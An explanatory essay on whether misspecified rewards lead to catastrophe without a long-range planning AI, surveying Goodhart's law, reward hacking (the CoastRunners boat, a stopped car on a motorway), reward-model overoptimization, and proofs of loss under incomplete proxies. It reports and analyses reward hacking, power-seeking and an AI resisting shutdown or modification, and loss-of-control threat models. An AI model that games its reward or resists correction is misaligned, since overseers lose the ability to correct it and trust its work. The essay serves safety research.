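# Whether a misspecified reward leads to catastrophe without a long-range planner

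## The question and the ideas it depends on

Reward misspecification is a gap between the objective that designers give an AI system, or train it on, and what they want from it. Most of what people want is hard to write down, so designers substitute something measurable, such as a game score or a user rating. A system can then score well without doing what the designers wanted. AI safety researchers disagree about how much harm this can cause. Some think that a powerful enough system with almost any wrong objective would bring about human extinction or something close to it. Others think that wrong objectives alone cause ordinary, repairable faults, and that catastrophe also requires a system that plans far ahead towards broad goals and gathers power on the way.

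### A boat that circled for points

The standard example of a misspecified reward is harmless. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers trained the agent on the score, assuming it would reflect finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

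DeepMind (2020) described the points as a shaping reward, a reward for intermediate steps meant to make the final goal easier to learn. Here the points changed the optimal policy, the best available rule for choosing actions, so the circling was not a failure of learning. A more capable agent with the same reward would have circled too.

Turning the CoastRunners example into a catastrophe, meaning large-scale and irreversible harm such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control, would require, among other things, a different world around the agent. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) lists what a formal model must contain before anyone can use it to test an argument for extinction, and CoastRunners does not meet these requirements. No outcome in the game represents human extinction. The agent would also need surroundings it could take apart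 for resources and some way around the restrictions people place on it, whether by manipulating people, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions, or exploiting something its designers did not know about. The lagoon trick is an example of the last of these, on a very small scale.

The rest of the answer depends on the agent, and this is the part people disagree about. Being a much stronger optimiser may be enough for catastrophe, or the agent may also have to be a planner with goals that extend beyond the game.

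### Rewards, proxies and pressure

The boat agent learned by reinforcement learning. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) explain the method in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk. Designers run the system on a task, score the result with a number called the reward, and adjust the system so that it scores better next time, without spelling out how to do the task. The reward is a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for the true one. Misspecification is a fault in this proxy, and reward hacking is behaviour that exploits the fault to score well in a way the designers did not want.

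Training usually aims at more than the next reward. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), an American engineering college, define the return at time *t* as the sum of all later rewards up to a final step *T*:

R(t) = r(t+1) + r(t+2) + … + r(T)

This works where the task breaks into episodes. An episode is a stretch of interaction that runs to a definite end, for example one boat race or one coding assignment. It may contain many rewards, such as the points for each target the boat hits, and the return adds them up. Some tasks have no natural end, and there the sum could grow for ever. The usual remedy is a discount rate γ, at least 0 and below 1, which shrinks each reward according to its distance:

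R(t) = r(t+1) + γ·r(t+2) + γ²·r(t+3) + …

With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, a reward delayed by fifty steps is worth about 0.5 per cent of its original value. With γ at 0.99, it is worth about 60 per cent. Discounting and episode length therefore determine how far ahead a system benefits from looking during training. Whether the trained system will have goals that extend beyond that point is a separate, disputed question.

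Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the true objective once someone optimises it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in 1975, about monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it and gives a simple model of their common set-up. A regulator cares about the true goal G(s) of each possible state s, but can act only on a proxy M(s). The regulator permits only the states where M(s) is at least some threshold c. Raising c increases the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly a process selects for high proxy scores compared with no selection. For example, an editor who assumes that long essays are thorough exerts little pressure by picking the longest of ten, but far more by picking the longest of ten million, which will probably be a very odd essay.

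Instrumental convergence concerns goals rather than measures. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help achieve nearly any final goal. The usual examples are gaining resources, improving oneself and avoiding shutdown. Bales and colleagues describe a system whose only goal is to prove theorems, which could still use money to hire research assistants or pay for computing. They also note exceptions, such as an agent whose goal is to do nothing and which therefore has little use for money.

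### Three claims that need separate support

Arguments that run from Goodhart's law to disaster tend to merge three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The harm claim is that optimising a proxy hard makes things worse by the true objective. This is a stronger claim than that the proxy and the objective can differ. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong version, in which it does damage. In their analysis, which version applies depends on how the discrepancy between measure and goal is distributed, and above all on how likely very large discrepancies are. As an example of the weak version, a firm that hires by exam marks may find that beyond a certain mark its recruits stop getting better, so that selecting for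 still higher marks wastes effort but does not make the recruits worse.

The catastrophe claim is that the harm from a misspecified reward grows until it is large-scale and irreversible. This does not follow from the harm claim, as the boat example shows. The agent did about as badly as possible at finishing the race, but nobody suffered. The worst outcome a system can cause depends on what it can affect, which a flaw in the reward does not determine.

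The convergence claim is that many different proxies lead to the same dangerous state of the world, such as humans losing control. It could be false even if the catastrophe claim were true. For example, a system that maximised this year's crop yield might ruin the soil, while one that minimised the price of electricity might wreck the grid, and the two disasters would have little in common. If the convergence claim holds, people can foresee the disaster without knowing exactly what is wrong with the objective, and one safeguard, such as a reliable off switch, protects against many different mistakes. Otherwise, every proxy needs its own analysis. The claim normally rests on instrumental convergence rather than Goodhart's law, which does not predict a common outcome. Alexander Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture, for example, attributes the catastrophe to power-seeking.

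### Four properties inside the word "agency"

Instrumental convergence is a thesis about agents, but definitions of "agent" vary in how much they require. Four properties matter for this dispute, and a system can have some without the others.

One property is searching over plans, which means comparing possible courses of action before taking one. A chess program does this. The boat agent may not have, since a steering habit reinforced by training would produce the same circles. Another property is scoring outcomes. In this field, a consequentialist objective scores results regardless of which actions produced them, whereas an objective such as "never state a falsehood" scores the actions themselves. Nobody expects satellite navigation to seize power, even though it has both properties in a modest form, searching over routes and scoring them by arrival time.

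It has no concern for the far future or the wider world. An objective has such concern, in the sense used here, if what happens there affects its score. An objective can also have one of these concerns without the other. Software that manages one person's pension may have an objective that extends forty years ahead but covers only that account. A program that balances traffic on a global computer network has an objective that includes machines on every continent but nothing later than the next few seconds. Long-horizon consequentialist agency, the ingredient in dispute, means choosing actions by their predicted effects on the world over a long future.

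The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws similar distinctions in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. He argues that for an AI to seek power as loss-of-control scenarios describe, plans must actually drive its behaviour. A language model might be able to plan but produce its output through some other process. The AI must also stick to its plans and consider seeking power as an option. It must care, at least in part, about outcomes over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. Its incentives must also favour the attempt. An AI may have a reason to seek power but still do better by not seeking it if ordinary behaviour serves it fairly well, if it dislikes the steps a takeover would require, or if it expects that an attempt would probably fail and have bad consequences. Carlsmith thinks that appeals to instrumental convergence often skip this comparison between seeking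 power and not seeking it.

Other authors divide the subject differently. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), for instance, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023)

 names underspecification (the system can reach a goal without instructions on how), directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. Directness of impact, the degree to which a system acts without a human in between, has no counterpart among the four properties above. It bears on how much damage a system can do, whatever its goals.

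The word "horizon" also has two uses here. The goal horizon is how far into the future a system cares about consequences. The task horizon is the length of task the system can complete, measured by the time a skilled human would need. A system that finishes a week's worth of programming in an hour, but doesn't care what happens after it hands in the code, has a long task horizon and a short goal horizon. The reverse is also possible. Carlsmith mentions a system that learns to be harmless and interprets this as minimising harm even in the distant future, which its designers never intended. Progress on longer tasks is therefore not direct evidence of longer-range goals.

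A goal horizon is "long" if it leaves enough time to gain power and use it, so no fixed number of years defines it. In Carlsmith's example, a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit in principle from hacking into extra computers, but it may not have long enough to do it. A faster system would need less time, so a shorter horizon could count as long.

### The two positions

On the first view, strong optimisation of almost any wrong objective is fatal. Kovarik and colleagues, who take no side, call this "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" and set out a representative argument for it. People will specify their values imperfectly, because notions such as happiness or being alive are hard to define formally. An agent with a wrong goal then has reasons to disrupt its surroundings, since it can use almost anything in them as a resource. Extreme disruption kills humans, who depend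 on those surroundings. Humans might also resist, so the agent has a reason to remove them early. Restrictions fail because a powerful agent has too many ways round them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) combines misspecification, Goodhart's law and instrumental convergence in a similar argument. It adds that training may not instil the specified objective anyway, so better specification would not be enough. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a form of Goodhart's law in which behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up, which could leave people little chance to learn from milder failures.

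On the opposing view, proxy failure is ordinary and correctable unless the system is a planner with far-reaching goals. People notice that the boat is going in circles and change the reward. OpenAI suggested several remedies at the time, including learning from human demonstrations, and thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling. It also warned that proxies sometimes lead to dangerous actions. Companies have a commercial reason to correct such failures, since a product that fails its users is bad for business. A system with no goals about the future has no reason to hide its faults or resist repair. Carlsmith, who takes the danger from planners seriously, thinks people can probably get a lot of useful intellectual work from systems that lack the dangerous combination of properties.

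Those who hold the first view have to show that harm keeps growing with optimisation pressure until it is irreversible, and that real systems can exert that much pressure. Kovarik and colleagues don't specify how much is required. Their hypothesis concerns the limit of extreme optimisation, which may be unattainable in practice. Proponents must also show that the result holds for the objectives developers actually use. Bales and colleagues report an objection by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that human intentions and training methods will constrain the goals of future systems, so a theorem about most conceivable goals might not apply to them. Finally, proponents must not assume a planner without saying so. Extinction-level Goodhart's Law covers goals of every kind, even a commitment to follow rules, but the step about taking the world apart for resources relies on instrumental reasons, which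 apply only to a system that chooses means to ends.

Those who hold the opposing view have to show that people can detect and reverse proxy failures in time. This is harder than the boat example suggests. Anyone watching could see the boat going in circles, but a system trained on human approval may learn to produce work that only looks good, without any plan to deceive, so that the people who are supposed to correct the error don't notice it. Correction may also become expensive once an economy depends on many such systems. Defenders of this view must also show that training on flawed rewards does not itself tend to produce planners with far-reaching goals. If it does, their exception for long-range planners covers most of the cases people worry about.

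## What Goodhart's law predicts on its own

Manheim and Garrabrant identify four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failure), which imply different amounts of harm. Only adversarial failure requires an agent with its own goals, and that agent doesn't need to plan far ahead.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Regressional failure comes from noise in the measure. Suppose an employer hires by a test, and each applicant's score is true ability plus an independent error. Ability averages 50, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10. The error averages zero and has the same spread. An applicant who scores 80 stands 30 points above the average, and since ability and error vary equally, each accounts on average for half of the excess. The employer should therefore expect an ability of 65. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling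 Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normally distributed quantities. For an error that averages zero it becomes:

expected true value = A + (proxy score − A) × V / (V + E)

Here A is the average true value, V is the variance of the true value (its standard deviation squared), and E is the variance of the error.

An employer who instead hires someone with a score of 90 can expect an ability of 70. The gap between score and ability has grown from 15 points to 20, but this recruit is still likely to be better than the one who scored 80. This regressional failure wastes half of the extra score but never makes the outcome worse. It is unavoidable because every inexact measure contains some error, and it requires no agent because sorting a list of scores is enough to produce it. It also doesn't push toward any particular outcome. The employer ends up with people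 who were lucky on the day, and someone who buys wine by its reviews ends up with overrated wine.

Extremal failure happens when selection reaches conditions unlike those in which people checked the proxy. As with noise, selection alone is enough to cause it. Wind gauges, for example, may read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits, so that recorded speed no longer tracks storm damage in the usual way. Gao and colleagues give an example from language models. A reward model learns to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. If longer answers are better throughout its training data, it may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps. The size of the harm can't be predicted from a good match within the observed range, because that match puts no bound on what happens outside it. The direction is also uncertain, since it depends on what the proxy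 got wrong.

Causal failure requires something that acts on the world instead of only choosing among its states. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills. Enough windmills in one area change the wind and invalidate the model. A teacher who alters pupils' marks makes them useless as a measure of learning but doesn't change what the pupils have learned. The harm therefore ranges from nothing to a policy that backfires, and its form depends on the causal links. Even a thermostat can fail this way if its sensor is beside the radiator, because it warms the sensor and leaves the room cold. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim treats failures that involve no opponent as especially important in the short term, and argues that causal mistakes by agentic AI are a harder problem than people usually appreciate.

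Adversarial failure involves a second agent with different goals. In a possibly untrue story, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more cobras than before. An adversary can also exploit a measure without being offered a reward. Suppose a supplier knows that hospitals choose equipment by a published score, and makes sure that the products with inflated scores also have the highest profit margins. Hospitals that rely on the score will then tend to choose the products that profit the supplier most. How bad this gets depends on what the other agent wants and can do. A cobra breeder wants the next payment and has no interest in the distant future. Different adversaries would push towards the same state only if they shared aims.

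### When large errors are common

Very large errors were rare in the employer's test. Independent errors can do more harm if very large ones are common enough. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when extreme values are rare but not vanishingly so. Fortunes have heavy tails, while human heights have light ones, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average. If ability and error both have light tails like those of the normal distribution, a very high score usually reflects a good deal of each. If the error has a much heavier tail, a very high score most probably comes from one enormous error and is almost no evidence of ability.

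El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out what happens for several combinations of true value and error, mostly assuming that the two are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. In the table below, a power law is a heavy-tailed distribution, and an exponential distribution has a lighter tail than any power law.

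| True value | Error | Expected true value as selection tightens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent | Keeps rising, though its correlation with the proxy slowly fades | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Exponential, independent | Rises, then levels off | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Power law, independent | Rises, then falls back to the average without selection | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
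| Exponential, never below 0 | Heavy-tailed, and largest where the true value is small | Falls towards 0, its minimum | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| No lower limit | Heaviest tail where the true value is worst | Falls without limit | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |

The names for these outcomes can mislead. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the effect benign if the true value still reaches its maximum, weak if it stays below some lower ceiling, and strong if it sinks to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier used "strong" whenever proxy and true value become negatively correlated among the top scorers. A true value that falls back to the unselected average is therefore strong by the older definition and only weak by the newer one. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) use "catastrophic" for much the same outcome, in which a system earns an arbitrarily high reward while being no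 more useful than the model it started from. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an online post about theorems of this kind, objected that doing as badly as if nobody had optimised is not very bad. The objection is fair, at least if "catastrophic" is meant to suggest human extinction.

Even a proxy that correlates strongly with the true value may allow only mild selection. As a rule of thumb for power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and true value. At a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping at least about half of the candidates, and at 0.99, at least the top 14 per cent. Safely choosing the top 1 per cent would take a correlation of 0.99995. Normal errors allow much stronger selection. At a correlation of 0.99, the researchers' approximation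 allows selection down to roughly one candidate in 50 billion before the correlation fades, and the true value keeps rising even then. The point at which selection becomes harmful also depends on the tail of the true value's distribution. In one example where both the true value and the error followed power laws, the harmful effect appeared only at a selection of about one in four million.

When the error is independent of the true value, selection can lose its earlier gains but can't push the average true value below where it started, however heavy the tails are. A candidate with a higher true value needs a smaller error to pass a given threshold, so it passes at least as often as a worse candidate does. Selection can lower the average below its starting point only if the error depends on the true value, as it would if the worst investments had the most exaggerated brochures. El-Mhamdi and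 Hoang's example of unlimited loss has this kind of dependence. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, so checking only the mean and variance wouldn't reveal the problem. But the error has a heavier tail for worse candidates, so strict selection favors them.

Dependence also upsets the simple rule that heavier error tails are worse. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, a lighter tail makes the true value fall faster. Even normal distributions can produce a loss. Their formula for the normal case gives an expected true value of roughly

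m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

at a high proxy threshold m, where a is the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is negative if errors tend to flatter bad candidates. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, which keeps the result positive. Without that assumption it can turn negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point on the proxy lowers the expected true value by a quarter of a point.

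Few people have measured these tails in real systems. Kwa and colleagues used two openly available reward models to score random text, text from a language model, and text constructed to score highly. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but they expect that future sources of reward may have heavier tails. They also accept that error and true value are probably not independent in practice.

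One reason for dependence is that a system can change the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender that offers a user one item after another, asks whether the next should be higher or lower on a scale, and adjusts by a fixed rule, without planning ahead. What the user asks for drifts towards what they have already seen, and the proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the rule, differing only in the size of the adjustments, proxy and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. But the version with the best proxy score achieved a true satisfaction of 986, less than 2 per cent of the best available, 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present the simulation as a suggestive toy, not as proof that Goodhart's law applies in practice.

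### Sudden drops and slow declines

Experiments with trained systems have found both kinds of decline. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, COVID-19 response, insulin dosing for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. As they made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell suddenly when capability passed some threshold.

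One of the sudden drops happened on a simulated motorway. The designers' true objective included short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge into the traffic, which slowed the other cars a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their car on the slip road. This kept the average speed high because the more numerous cars on the motorway didn't have to slow down, but the passengers in the stopped car made no progress. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would have given little warning of this. Checking the correlation between proxy and true reward would not have helped much either, since it stayed positive in most of the settings.

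The failures had little in common. In the COVID-19 simulation, which left political consequences out of the proxy, the larger network imposed restrictions before the public could see signs of infection. In the diabetes simulation, the larger network gave more insulin, which reduced the patient's medical risk but cost more money. A patient who could afford the treatment might not call that a failure. None of these agents moved towards gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, but this is only weak evidence against convergence because the simulations gave them hardly any opportunity to do either.

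Later in 2022, Gao and colleagues measured a smoother decline in language models. Human judgements are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of human judges, and its verdicts counted as the truth. Smaller reward models learned from those verdicts and served as proxies. The researchers then optimised answers against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods the true score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in true score followed a simple formula:

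gain = d × (α − β × d)

The distance d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's usual output (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). The constants α and β are fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, beyond which the formula predicts answers worse than unoptimised ones. The researchers chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and its predictions were accurate up to n = 60,000.

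Best-of-n sampling only sorts the answers a model writes, so it produced the decline without adding any planning of its own. Noise alone can't explain the decline, because in the regressional case the true score keeps rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute it to extremal failure, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. They did not expect their experiments to capture adversarial failure, because the models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warned that the pattern might not hold for models that could.

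Unlike Pan and colleagues, Gao and colleagues found that a policy model (the model that writes the answers) with 6 billion parameters over-optimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion. A likely explanation is that Pan and colleagues' larger networks could find strategies that smaller ones missed, while Gao and colleagues' larger model started with better answers but didn't optimise the proxy any harder. The main comparison covered only two sizes, so it doesn't settle whether more capable models are safer.

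Later work has confirmed the decline and begun to explain where it starts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train no separate reward model, so the problem persists without an explicit proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the best achievable true score depends on the amount of preference data, meaning judgements about which of two answers is better. They used a judge with 70 billion parameters and proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion. The peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that term alone, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the peak by only about 40 per cent. More data therefore allows more optimisation before the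 true score declines, but each further gain requires far more data than the last. Their theorem limits the possible gain but does not cover how far the true score falls if optimisation continues past the peak.

### From a failing proxy to loss of control

*Take Goodhart Seriously* uses the tail results to argue that continued optimisation of general-purpose AI is liable to end in irreversible loss of control. It treats flawed objectives as inevitable, and imperfect training too, because data, computing power and model capacity are finite. Whether the resulting errors become harmful under strong optimisation depends on the tails. Nobody can measure the tail of the error without a formal statement of the true goal, and the error can grow in many dimensions when the proxy stands in for complex human preferences. The paper concludes that the strong regime is a "plausible default" and that nobody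 can locate the breaking point in advance. From this and instrumental convergence, it infers that people will lose control of such systems once the systems are capable enough.

The claim about the default goes further than the tail results do. Not knowing which regime applies is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence for the worst regime. If the error is independent of the true value, even a very heavy tail only returns the true value to the average of the candidate pool. In a pool of barely trained networks, the average system is useless, but it doesn't work against its designers. For behaviour to become progressively opposed to what developers intended, as the paper warns it could, the error must depend on the true value in an unfavourable way. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give some reason to expect this, though they describe their reasoning as speculative. If a measure has no extreme values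 but the true goal has a long tail of disasters, the disasters appear as enormous errors in the measure's favour. How much damage this implies would depend on how common disasters are among the highest-scoring systems, which nobody has measured.

The paper makes the step to loss of control conditional on the instrumental convergence of agentic systems, which is not part of Goodhart's law. Without that condition, the simulated recommender illustrates the tail results as well as any AI takeover would. In the theorems, each candidate has only a proxy score and a true value. There are no operators, attempts at correction, or future in which a system could benefit from having escaped control. A very low true value might equally describe a takeover or a system that produces gibberish.

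The paper also has an argument that does not depend on a planner. Parameter settings that make a model hard to modify or switch off should earn higher scores, so training should favour them. This holds only if training includes situations in which interruption reduces reward and the system can resist it. A system trained on short, separate exercises that nobody interrupts gains nothing by resisting. Where training does include such situations, it might instil resistance as a habit, without any long-range goal. But that depends on the training environment and doesn't follow from a misspecified reward alone. The paper's remedy is a principled limit on optimisation, but it is hard to leave a safety margin before a breaking point that nobody can locate.

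The theorems and experiments support predicting a loss on the true objective, which may be abrupt and, if the error depends on the true value, may be very large. They don't indicate that different proxies lead to the same disaster, or that the system would have a motive to resist repair. People must still notice the fault before they can repair it. To test whether such faults can be detected, Pan and colleagues built detectors that compared a new agent's actions with those of an agent known to be acceptable. Each detector they reported in detail did well on some tasks but scored below 60 per cent on at least one, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

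## Proofs that a wrong objective ends in catastrophe

The theorems about heavy tails predict that optimisation will leave people worse off than before only if the error in the proxy depends on the true value. Other proofs start from the facts that objectives leave things out and that people can convey only a limited amount about what they want. They derive unlimited or near-total loss without mentioning power-seeking, because they assume the optimiser starts with a great deal of control.

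### Objectives that leave something out

Suppose a town has 100 units of water, split evenly between irrigation and drinking. It puts the supply under the control of a machine whose only objective is to maximise irrigation. The machine diverts water to irrigation until none is left to drink, because its objective gives drinking water no value and each unit diverted increases irrigation.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the world has several attributes that people care about. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources prevent all of them from rising together. A robot optimises a proxy that covers only some of the attributes. The first theorem is that if the optimisation settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the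 robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the optimisation would not have settled.

How bad the minimum is depends on what people value. Suppose the town's welfare is the square root of the irrigation water plus the square root of the drinking water. The even split scores 14.1 and the machine's final choice scores 10, a loss of less than a third. Now suppose the machine behaves identically, but welfare is instead the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the two amounts, so each halving of the drinking water lowers welfare by one point. The even split scores 11.3, a split of 99 to 1 scores 6.6, and leaving a ten-thousandth of a unit to drink scores about −6.6. The loss grows without limit as the drinking water approaches zero.

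Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually reduces welfare below any given level. Moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either physically impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Diminishing returns tend to produce the first condition, since each extra unit of an attribute then adds less welfare for the resources it uses. In their example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Optimising a proxy made of any two of these eventually leaves total welfare below where it started, although welfare rises at first when the two are revenue and engagement quality.

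This means that optimising different proxies does harm in the same way, by reducing whatever they omit, but the outcomes can differ. A machine that maximised drinking water would leave the same town with dry fields. The outcomes would coincide if most objectives omitted the same thing. One plausible candidate is people's ability to change the objective, which few task descriptions mention. If maintaining that ability used up resources that the machine could redirect, the first theorem would imply that optimising many different objectives reduces the ability to its minimum.

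That is as close as the model comes to predicting loss of control, and its assumptions already give the robot most of the control. People in the model can't change the world themselves and must work through the robot. The robot can eventually reach whatever feasible state its proxy ranks highest, or come as close as possible, and nobody competes with it for the resources. A real system with a wrong objective would usually have to obtain the water rights first, from people who wanted to keep them, a step the model leaves out.

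However, the robot doesn't have to be a planner. It improves its proxy a little at a time, and a fixed rule that opened the irrigation tap slightly further each day would produce the same result in the town. This kind of harm therefore doesn't require long-range goals if a system already runs everything that matters and nobody intervenes.

When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell allow people to replace the proxy or switch off the robot at regular intervals, loss is no longer guaranteed. People can then obtain steady improvements if the robot does not waste resources, the proxy always contains the attributes that matter most at the time, and the world changes slowly compared with the intervals. If the robot can also leave alone the attributes the proxy omits, the process can reach the best possible state. The researchers add that the robot must not hinder people's ability to adjust the proxy, which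 their model guarantees because the off signal always works. The two sides disagree about whether a real system would have any reason to block that signal.

### Objectives that leave nothing out

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that listing everything people care about is not enough to avoid catastrophe. In its model, developers train an agent until its values pass some test of similarity to human values, then let it optimise the world. The agent's values count as catastrophic if expected human value falls to the lowest level available as the agent's optimising power grows without limit. This is a weaker sense of catastrophe than human extinction, since the lowest level in one of the paper's examples is a train crash.

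Their test for a complete list requires the agent to care about every attribute that people care about, but not to weigh the attributes as people do. A restaurant agent with a fixed budget might value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, yet weigh meals so heavily that it sacrifices satisfaction entirely. When the range of possible states is bounded, every efficient state (one where no attribute can rise without another falling) can be reached by optimizing some proxy of this kind. The possible damage therefore depends on how badly people rate the worst efficient state. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that such a proxy can drive human value to the lowest level in the whole model only if the set of possible states is unusual.

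They also consider tests of accuracy. Two trains approach a junction with two switches, so there are four possible settings. People rate the three safe settings 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the setting that makes the trains collide 0. An agent that agrees about the safe settings but rates the collision 1 is right about three of the four states and will choose the collision. In a finite world where people consider no state perfect, one such mistake is enough for catastrophe, however many states there are. In a continuous world, some catastrophic proxy will still pass a test that requires close agreement on all but a tiny share of states, because its values can match people's except for a narrow spike at the worst state.

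These results prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues describe their spiked function as not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the test is strict. Estimating the risk would require assumptions about which functions training tends to produce. An obvious starting point is to assume that training favors simple functions, but which functions count as simple depends on the language used to describe them. The results also don't support the convergence claim, because other agents that passed the test could have a spike elsewhere, including at a state people would like.

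### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the stronger claim that virtually any fixed consequentialist objective leads to catastrophe if the agent pursuing it is capable enough. Its main theorem concerns how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain for such an agent to be safe.

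In the model, a designer fixes the proxy, then the agent learns how the world works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score. Each outcome has a true reward, between −1 and 1, that reflects what the designer wants. The model defines catastrophe using two reference levels.

The upper level comes from uninformed policies, which are ways of acting that contain no information about the world or the designer's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, doing little good or harm. The contemporary value is the best expected true reward that an uninformed policy can achieve, and it roughly represents how things stand before any AI acts.

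The lower level, the primordial value, is the best expected true reward from optimising a reward function that contains no information about the world or the designer's preferences. One such function is an untrained network that scores a robot's camera images. A superintelligent robot that set out to maximise this score might rearrange the world into something people wouldn't recognise. Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is far above it. They choose a safety threshold between the two and call performance below it catastrophic.

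The theorem also depends on attainability, which is the highest probability with which an agent that understood the world could bring about a given outcome. The designer doesn't know exactly what the world is like, so the researchers average this probability over the possibilities. Their Theorem 1 states that a safe proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

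(1/p) × D, where D = v·log₂(v/q) + (1 − v)·log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))

Here p is the average attainability of the most attainable outcome and v is the safety threshold. The primordial term q is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that such arbitrary optimisation produces. D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures how far v is from q.

For example, if the threshold is 0.5, the primordial term is 0.01 and the attainability is one in a million, then D is about 2.33 bits and the proxy needs at least 2.33 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes.

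A simplified case explains the multiplication. Suppose outcomes fall into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be possible, and the designer must fix the proxy before anyone knows which one. The agent will choose the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest. If 1 per cent of outcomes are good, an uninformed ranking puts a good outcome at the top of about 1 per cent of the groups. Raising that share to half takes at least 2.33 bits of information per group on average, or 2.33 million bits in total. Marklund and colleagues compare this to a contingency plan that has another choice ready whenever the earlier ones prove impossible.

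### Whether the requirement is astronomical

A plain-text file of 0.3 megabytes could hold a short novel. If that much information came entirely from people choosing between pairs of answers, the designer would need at least 2.3 million choices, because each supplies at most one bit. A large company could pay for that many. Marklund and colleagues discuss a case that needs far more information, in which a coding agent maintains a company's software and an outcome is the entire record of future prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one such record might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of them.

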